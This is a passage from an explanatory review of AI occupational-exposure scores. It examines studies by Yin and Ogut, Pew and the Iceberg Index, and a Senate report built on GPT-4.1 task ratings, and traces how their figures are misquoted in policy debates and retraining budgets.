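Their main index therefore treats older workers as less adaptable but makes no deduction for very young ones. That choice is debatable because, as Manning and Aguirre point out, even a modest loss of earnings early in a career can add up over the following decades. They also tested versions of the index that include the share of workers under 25. Adaptive capacity as they define it concerns people who have a job to lose, so it barely applies to a young person who never gets a first office job.

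There is much less evidence on race. Yin and Ogut estimated which workers the Claude data represent by combining each occupation's share of conversations with the demographics of its workers. Compared with the US workforce, the estimated group has a larger share of graduates and workers from higher-wage occupations, and a smaller share of workers from occupations that employ many Black or disabled people.

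Yin and Ogut inferred demographics from occupations and had no data on individual users, so their result doesn't show that Black workers use Claude less than their colleagues. It does mean scores based on Claude use contain the least information about some of the workers with the most to lose.

Results for particular groups are fragile for the same reason. Yin and Ogut found that the relationship between exposure and employment for women was positive with data from Claude's enterprise channel and negative with every other measure they compared. For workers under 25, it was positive with Anthropic's observed exposure and negative with Microsoft's Copilot score. A researcher with only one of these two scores could have reported that AI was helping young workers or harming them, depending on which one they used.

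### Men's and women's jobs since 2017

*Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center analysis, compares actual US employment in 2017–19 with that from January 2023 to June 2026. Pew scored 480 occupations by how far generative AI could do or assist with their important tasks, on a scale from 0, for the least exposed occupation, to 3.5.

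For each additional point of exposure, men's employment grew by 6.3% and women's by 0.2%. The percentages compound along the scale. In the least exposed occupations, Pew's model has men's employment falling by 4.9% and women's by 0.1%. Adding three and a half points of exposure gives

men: 0.951 × 1.063^3.5 = 1.178, a rise of 17.8%

women: 0.999 × 1.002^3.5 = 1.006, a rise of about 0.6% (0.5% in Pew's own table, presumably because the inputs here are rounded)

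Men's employment grew far more than women's in the most exposed occupations, but women's employment there did not fall. In the least exposed occupations, women did better than men.

Clerical jobs rank below the top of Pew's exposure scale. Financial managers score 3.20, software developers 3.10 and accountants 3.09, while bank tellers score only 1.64, according to *Men see stronger job growth than women in AI-exposed occupations, Pew finds* (2026). Clerical work matters more when Pew divides workers by education, because women without a four-year degree often work as secretaries, receptionists and customer service representatives. The table shows the change in employment for each additional point of exposure.

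| Education | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| High school diploma or less | +8.8% | −9.5% |
| Some college, including associate degrees | +3.6% | −6.0% |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | +0.8% (not significant) | +0.7% (not significant) |
| All | +6.3% | +0.2% |

The percentage changes for men and women with the least education are similar in size but opposite in direction, and they apply to very different numbers of people. Men without degrees mostly work in less exposed jobs such as truck driving and construction. In a hypothetical clerical occupation with 5,000 such men and 95,000 such women, an 8.8% rise would add 440 men, while a 9.5% fall would remove about 9,000 women.

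Women's employment barely changes with exposure overall, even though it falls steeply in two of the three education groups, probably because the workforce has become better educated. Suppose an office employs 60 women without degrees and 40 with them, and some years later it employs 50 of each. The number without degrees has fallen by 17%, although the office still employs 100 women. Part of the decline among less educated women may therefore reflect graduates filling jobs that used to be open to people without a degree. This would still be bad for women without degrees, but it would not mean that AI had eliminated their jobs.

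The dates also make it hard to attribute the changes to AI. The midpoints of Pew's two periods are about six years apart, and more than four of those years came before ChatGPT. Clerical work was already shrinking. In the data that Autor and Thompson used, the number of US bookkeeping clerks fell by about 1% a year between 1980 and 2018. If that trend had continued, the occupation would have lost about 6% more between Pew's two periods even without generative AI.

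Pew partly avoids this problem by comparing men and women within the same occupation. A long decline that affected both sexes equally would lower both growth rates but leave the gap unchanged. The comparison can't rule out trends that affected women more, such as older secretaries retiring and not being replaced, and Pew does not conclude that AI caused the gap. Running the same comparison on two earlier periods, such as 2011–13 and 2017–19, would show how much of the gap existed before generative AI.

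### What official projections add

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the decline will continue, with employment in office and administrative support occupations falling by 4%, or 752,100 jobs, over a decade. That averages 0.4% a year, slower than the long decline in bookkeeping, though the projection also covers office jobs that may shrink less.

The actual fall could be faster. According to the economist Gad Levanon, the Bureau's employment figures for 2025 show clerical and sales occupations "breaking sharply downward" while growth in much professional and managerial work accelerated. Levanon concludes that the Felten index and the 2023 ratings "predicted the wrong casualties", because they score much professional work at least as high as clerical work.

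That criticism is fair when applied to people who used the scores as forecasts of job loss, which the scores' creators mostly warned against. The pattern behind it is also what one would expect if AI helps professionals but replaces some clerks, or if cheaper professional services attract new customers and cheaper record-keeping doesn't. But clerical employment would have declined in the 2025 figures even without AI. To estimate AI's part in the decline, researchers would need to measure how far clerical employment has fallen below its earlier trend and check whether it has fallen furthest where employers adopted AI.

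## How the figures enter policy debates

Researchers who publish exposure scores usually warn that the scores are not forecasts of job losses. Headlines, speeches and government plans that cite the figures often omit these warnings, as well as details such as whether a percentage refers to wages, tasks or people.

### A chatbot's ratings in the Senate

*The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*, an October 2025 report by the minority staff of the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, estimated that AI and automation could replace 97 million US jobs within ten years, well over half of the total. The staff work for Senator Bernie Sanders, the committee's senior minority member.

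The staff gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model 15,638 O\*NET tasks from 774 occupations and asked how far AI or machines could automate each one within ten years. The possible answers were not at all, with a human in the loop, partially, or fully. The staff combined the answers into an automation score for each occupation, counting core tasks twice as much as supplemental ones. They then converted each score into a percentage of workers displaced and multiplied that percentage by 2023 employment.

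The conversion turns a rating of tasks into a count of lost jobs, and the staff give no formula or justification for it. Suppose GPT-4.1 rates every task in an occupation as partially automatable, and that rating counts as one half. The occupation would score 50%, so the calculation would count half of its workers as losing their jobs, even though AI can't complete any of their tasks alone. The calculation also leaves out what automation would cost, whether employers would adopt it and how demand would respond.

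The results differ greatly from scores for language models because the question covers robots and other machines. In the model, 81% of hand labourers and freight movers lose their jobs, compared with 54% of software developers.

In their report, the staff acknowledge the "inherent limitations of ChatGPT" and call the result one potential future, in which corporations push ahead aggressively. The figure then appeared in a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers*; in Axios' *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds* (2025); and in a Sanders speech printed in the Congressional Record (2026).

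| Where the figure appears | Wording | Is ChatGPT named as the source? | What remains of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate HELP Committee minority staff, text | "could replace nearly 100 million jobs" | Yes | "no one knows exactly what will happen" |
| Senate HELP Committee minority staff, title | "Could Destroy Nearly 100 Million U.S Jobs in a Decade" | No | "could" |
| Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, press release | "could replace up to 97 million jobs" | Yes | "could" and "up to" |
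| Axios, headline | "could erase 100 million U.S. jobs" | No | "could" |
| Congressional Record, speech of 25 February 2026 | "could replace nearly 100 million jobs" | No | "could" |

The staff simplified the figure before journalists did. Their report's title left out both ChatGPT and the statement that nobody knows what will happen. Axios did mention ChatGPT in its article. In a Senate speech, Sanders attributed the figure to "a well-researched report" and announced a bill to stop the construction of new AI data centres.

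In the draft of that bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), the findings about jobs are predictions and plans attributed to business leaders, such as a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. The findings do not include the 97 million figure. The bill cites no method for the predictions, so they are even harder to check than the chatbot's ratings.

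Rinehart (2025), in *Senator Sanders’ AI Report Ignores the Data on AI and Inequality*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, rightly objects that the Senate model provides little information on what automation costs firms or how they would reassign tasks. Rinehart also points out that Americans leave or lose jobs 480 to 720 million times in a normal decade, which makes the Senate figure of 100 million look small. This comparison is much weaker, because employers refill most of those jobs, whereas the Senate figure counts jobs that would no longer exist.

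The Senate staff also changed the meaning of a figure they quoted. They wrote that Goldman Sachs predicted "the worldwide loss of" 300 million full-time jobs. Goldman Sachs had said that AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million jobs to automation, and the same forecast assumed AI would replace only about 7% of US workers. The staff also cite a finding by OpenAI researchers that AI could affect more than half of the tasks in 46% of jobs. That figure appears to come from the version of the 2023 ratings that gives full weight to software that did not yet exist.

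Dropping a single word can also change what a figure means. In the Senate, Sanders correctly cited a 16% "relative decline" in employment among young workers in exposed jobs, from the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. An op-ed on his website, *Artificial intelligence is coming for the working class. We must fight back*, called it a "16% decline". A relative decline also includes growth elsewhere, which accounts for much of the 19% gap the study later reported.

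### From wages to workers

A second figure was quoted without its unit. *The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) compared the skills of 151 million US workers with more than 13,000 AI tools. It counts a skill as automatable if a language model could use existing tools to do tasks that need it. These skills account for 11.7% of the value of US wages, or about $1.2 trillion.

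Chopra and colleagues call this the maximum technical exposure, because a skill counts if AI has shown the ability in just one setting. They compare the index to a map of earthquake zones, which shows where the risk is but not when an earthquake will happen.

Fortune (2025) reported the result under a headline about AI replacing nearly 12% of the US workforce, as did PYMNTS's *MIT Says AI Could Replace Nearly 12% of US Workforce*. Both articles explain further down that the index doesn't forecast layoffs. In an article about Sanders's proposed ban on data centres, Tom's Hardware wrote that AI could replace "up to 11.7% of American workers". This wording applies the percentage to people, although it originally referred to wages, and describes AI as replacing workers rather than performing some of their skills.

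Suppose a firm has ten engineers who earn $150,000 each and 90 assistants who earn $50,000 each. AI can do 30% of each engineer's work and 5% of each assistant's. This exposed work accounts for $675,000 of the firm's $6 million in wages, or 11.25%. But it equals the work of only 7.5 of the 100 employees, and AI can't do anyone's whole job. The share of wages is higher than the share of work because the better-paid employees are more exposed.

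According to PYMNTS, Tennessee included the index's findings in its AI plan, and Utah was preparing a similar report. Tennessee released its plan on 24 November 2025 (State of Tennessee, *Tennessee Sets Bold Course for AI Leadership*, 2025), before either article appeared, so it probably got the figure from the researchers and not from the press. One of the paper's co-authors works at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, others work for Utah's AI policy office, and one belongs to North Carolina's legislature.

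Such close contact should help officials understand the index's limits, but some of the people who would use the index also helped to produce it, which makes outside criticism more important. For example, Chopra and colleagues argue that states need new indices because GDP, income and unemployment together explain less than 5% of the variation in theirs. Those indicators would explain just as little of a list of random numbers, so the low figure doesn't show that states need a new index. A better test would be whether the index predicts something state officials later have to deal with, such as claims for unemployment benefits.

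### How far the 2023 scores have travelled

Lund and colleagues, who work for Cohere, a company that sells AI, argue that studies reusing the 2023 task ratings have gradually stopped mentioning their limitations. The ratings describe early 2023 technology and American jobs, and they treat each job as a list of separate tasks. The original paper states that its exposure analysis "would largely be invalidated" if lists of tasks do not represent how most work is done.

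Matching American occupations to local ones adds another source of error to studies outside the United States. The Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard could include only occupations that matched cleanly. A 2026 study of the UK by Serôdio converted the American codes into British ones, which assumes that matching occupations involve the same work. A British official who reads about "exposed jobs" may therefore be relying on 2023 ratings of American job tasks that were converted to British occupations.

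Even careful critics can also leave out part of the definition of exposure. In their summary, Lund and colleagues define it as the percentage of tasks that a language model can "assist with". They explain only later that AI has to halve the time a task takes for the task to count. Anyone who read only the summary would think that a task counts as exposed even if AI saves a minute or two.

TechEquity's *AI & Jobs*, a website by a US advocacy group, wrongly describes a task as exposed only if AI could do it at least as well as an expert. Under the 2023 rubric, many tasks count as exposed even though a person still does much of the work.

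Some researchers use "exposure" to mean the risk of automation, others the potential for AI to help workers, and others any kind of change. The ILO warned in February 2026 that policymakers "frequently treat these as interchangeable". Accounts of the ILO's research on women have also misreported its figures, presenting shares of occupations as shares of jobs.

### What a ranking does to a training budget

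These distinctions affect how funding is allocated. Yin and Ogut divided a hypothetical $10 billion worker retraining fund in two ways, using one ranking of occupations weighted by how often they appear in Claude conversations and another weighted by how many people work in them. Under the first ranking, $3.87 billion (39%) goes to occupations that don't count as exposed under the second.

Suppose two occupations are equally exposed. Programmers make up 1% of the workforce and 9% of conversations with AI, while clerks make up 3% of the workforce and 1% of conversations. A fund that divided its money between the two occupations by their share of conversations would give programmers 90%, compared with 25% if it divided the money by number of workers.

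In Yin and Ogut's exercise, the $3.87 billion goes under the Claude ranking to occupations that pay above-median wages and where more than 60% of workers have a degree. Under the workforce ranking, it goes to middle-wage occupations whose share of graduates is closer to the national average. Yin and Ogut also compared the rankings on fifteen measures, including wages, education and health. The Claude ranking is more closely linked to high pay and education, and less closely to smoking, short sleep and severe distress. With so many comparisons, some differences could be due to chance, but the pattern fits what is known about Claude's users.

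Yin and Ogut worry most about occupations whose workers are economically vulnerable and rarely appear in the data, such as personal care, food preparation and building maintenance. They point out that these workers may show little recorded use because they have limited access to AI or have already lost their jobs. Recorded use may also be low because language models can't do physical work such as cleaning a building. Their exercise shows that the choice of weights can redirect billions of dollars, but it doesn't show that the workforce ranking is right, especially since a similar adjustment ranked cashiers implausibly high.

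Exposed workers also differ in how much help they need. The estimate of 6.1 million exposed workers with little capacity to adapt accounts for savings and age, and using it to divide the fund would send the money mainly to clerical workers. Yin and Ogut say that their exercise does not calculate welfare, so it can't show which division of the fund would do the most good.

The choice of index can affect whether low-paid or high-paid workers appear more exposed. The ILO brief finds that Frey and Osborne's scores correlate negatively with wages (−0.56), while those of Felten and colleagues correlate positively (0.54). A ministry that wanted to concentrate on low-paid workers could cite the first index as evidence, and one that wanted to help professionals could cite the second.

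### Early warning, better data or preparation

The ILO still thinks exposure scores are worth using as "early warning indicators" of which occupations are likely to change. It advises governments to combine them with data on employment, wages and job changes, and with surveys of AI adoption. In an opinion piece for IZA World of Labor, Michelle Yin argues that because different models can give very different ratings, researchers should publish a range of estimates, and governments should not base retraining or education policy on a single model's figure.

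Publishing a range is better than publishing one number, but a national range doesn't help an official decide which courses to fund. It would be more useful to show how often each occupation ranks among the most exposed under different measures. If data entry clerks were in the top quarter under nine measures out of ten, and lawyers under four, the official would know that the high ranking of data entry clerks depends much less on the choice of measure. Several measures use the same 2023 labels, so those would have to count as one.

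Even a good early warning will miss some jobs. The ILO gives the example of typewriter mechanics, whose work disappeared when offices switched to computers, even though no machine took over repairing typewriters. Exposure in neighbouring occupations can also affect workers. If AI reduced the number of paralegal jobs, some paralegals might apply for work in compliance or office administration, which would increase competition for those jobs even if AI hadn't changed them.

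Equitable Growth accepts that, until better data are available, exposure scores can suggest where government support might be needed. It cites a tracker, built with California's employment department, that follows unemployment insurance claims by AI exposure. Claims rose among highly exposed workers who were highly educated, worked in technology or worked in San Francisco. The tracker's creators warn that other economic changes could explain the increase. This seems a sensible way for a government to use exposure scores, because it checks them against actual claims and can lead to help for people who have lost their jobs, whatever the cause.

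TechEquity puts more emphasis on data from workers and from companies that adopt AI. It reviewed 28 of the publications that news articles and opinion pieces cite most often. Thirteen find that AI is causing or will cause significant job displacement, thirteen find the effects unclear, and two expect new jobs to make up for any losses. More than half of the thirteen that find significant displacement used an AI model to judge what AI can do.

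TechEquity concludes that the more cautious studies are more rigorous but "don't make headlines". Its review offers little support for the claim about headlines, because it includes only studies that the media cite widely, and as many of those studies are uncertain about displacement as predict it. The review also can't show what research as a whole finds. Any of the thirteen studies predicting displacement that use the same ratings are not independent of one another.

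Adoption data would not settle which workers need help either. Official projections show slightly slower job growth in occupations with higher observed exposure. Yin and Ogut instead used a survey of how many workers use AI, and found that each standard deviation increase in use went with projected growth that was 1.67 percentage points faster over ten years. This is probably because many people who use AI at work are in growing professions. A government that used adoption rates to choose whom to retrain could therefore send the money to people whose jobs are in demand and give little to receptionists who rarely use AI.

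Lund and colleagues want governments to stop relying on predictions about particular occupations and to prepare for several possible outcomes. They cite Narayanan and Kapoor, who recommend "no regret" policies that are worth having however AI develops, such as stronger worker protections and early-warning systems. They also suggest agreeing in advance on what would trigger a response. For example, a state could extend unemployment benefits whenever claims from an occupation stay 20% above normal for six months, without having to prove that AI was responsible.

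A company that sells AI may prefer this approach to published counts of jobs at risk, but that is not a reason to reject it. Its main weakness is that the trigger responds only after people have lost their jobs. It also works better for some policies than for others. Unemployment insurance can cover everyone without ranking occupations, but a college planning courses has to decide which jobs to train people for. Exposure scores may help with that decision, alongside local vacancies and wages, if the college can change its courses when the evidence changes.

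Lund and colleagues also recommend asking workers, who know things about their jobs that no task list contains. They describe a study by Shao and colleagues in which 1,500 workers helped assess 844 tasks, partly by saying which ones they wanted AI to take over. Workers did not want automation for some of the tasks that AI could do. Lund and colleagues expect exposure scores to overstate displacement where workers can act on such preferences, but many workers have little say in what their employer automates.

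### Who holds the data

Much of the evidence for these decisions comes from AI companies. OpenAI staff helped write the 2023 rubric, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI hold the records of how people use their products. It isn't obvious which way their commercial interests would bias the results. An AI company benefits if customers believe its product can do a lot of work, but also if governments believe the product helps workers and does not replace them.

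Outside researchers can check some of these figures but not others. Anthropic has published five releases of data on the tasks people use Claude for, in enough detail for Yin and Ogut to rebuild its exposure score and criticise it. OpenAI's public figures cover only broad groups of occupations, so researchers can't run a similar test on them. Companies have good privacy reasons to publish totals rather than conversations, but this means outsiders can't re-sort the same conversations with a different method.

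A company can also change the figures without intending to. The ranking of occupations in Anthropic's data changed more between its second and third releases (a correlation of 0.92), when Claude Code launched, than between its fourth and fifth (0.98), when there was no major launch. The estimated effect of exposure on employment also moved about four times as much in the earlier period. Anthropic introduced a new model in that period too, so Yin and Ogut can't attribute the whole change to new users. But a government that tied funding to such a ranking would let a company's product launches influence who gets the money.

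Equitable Growth wants better public data, and Yin and Ogut want researchers to link usage logs to surveys that represent all workers. The Senate staff propose legally requiring companies to report when layoffs are due to automation. These reports would be valuable if they were reliable, but TechEquity argues that companies have already blamed AI for layoffs meant to correct over-hiring during the pandemic. A company may not know the cause itself if it adopted AI and lost customers in the same year. The reports would be easier to verify if companies instead listed which AI systems they had introduced and how many people they employed in each occupation before and after.

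An existing public survey may already be large enough to measure AI adoption by occupation. Estimating the share of workers in an occupation who use AI, to within five percentage points, takes about 385 respondents, or roughly 300,000 for 800 occupations. Yin and Ogut based their employment estimates on the American Community Survey, which gave them about 1.3 million records a year. Adding one question on AI use to that survey could produce adoption rates for most occupations, though the smallest would still have too few respondents. The question would not show which tasks people use AI for, so researchers would still need longer surveys or the companies' own records.
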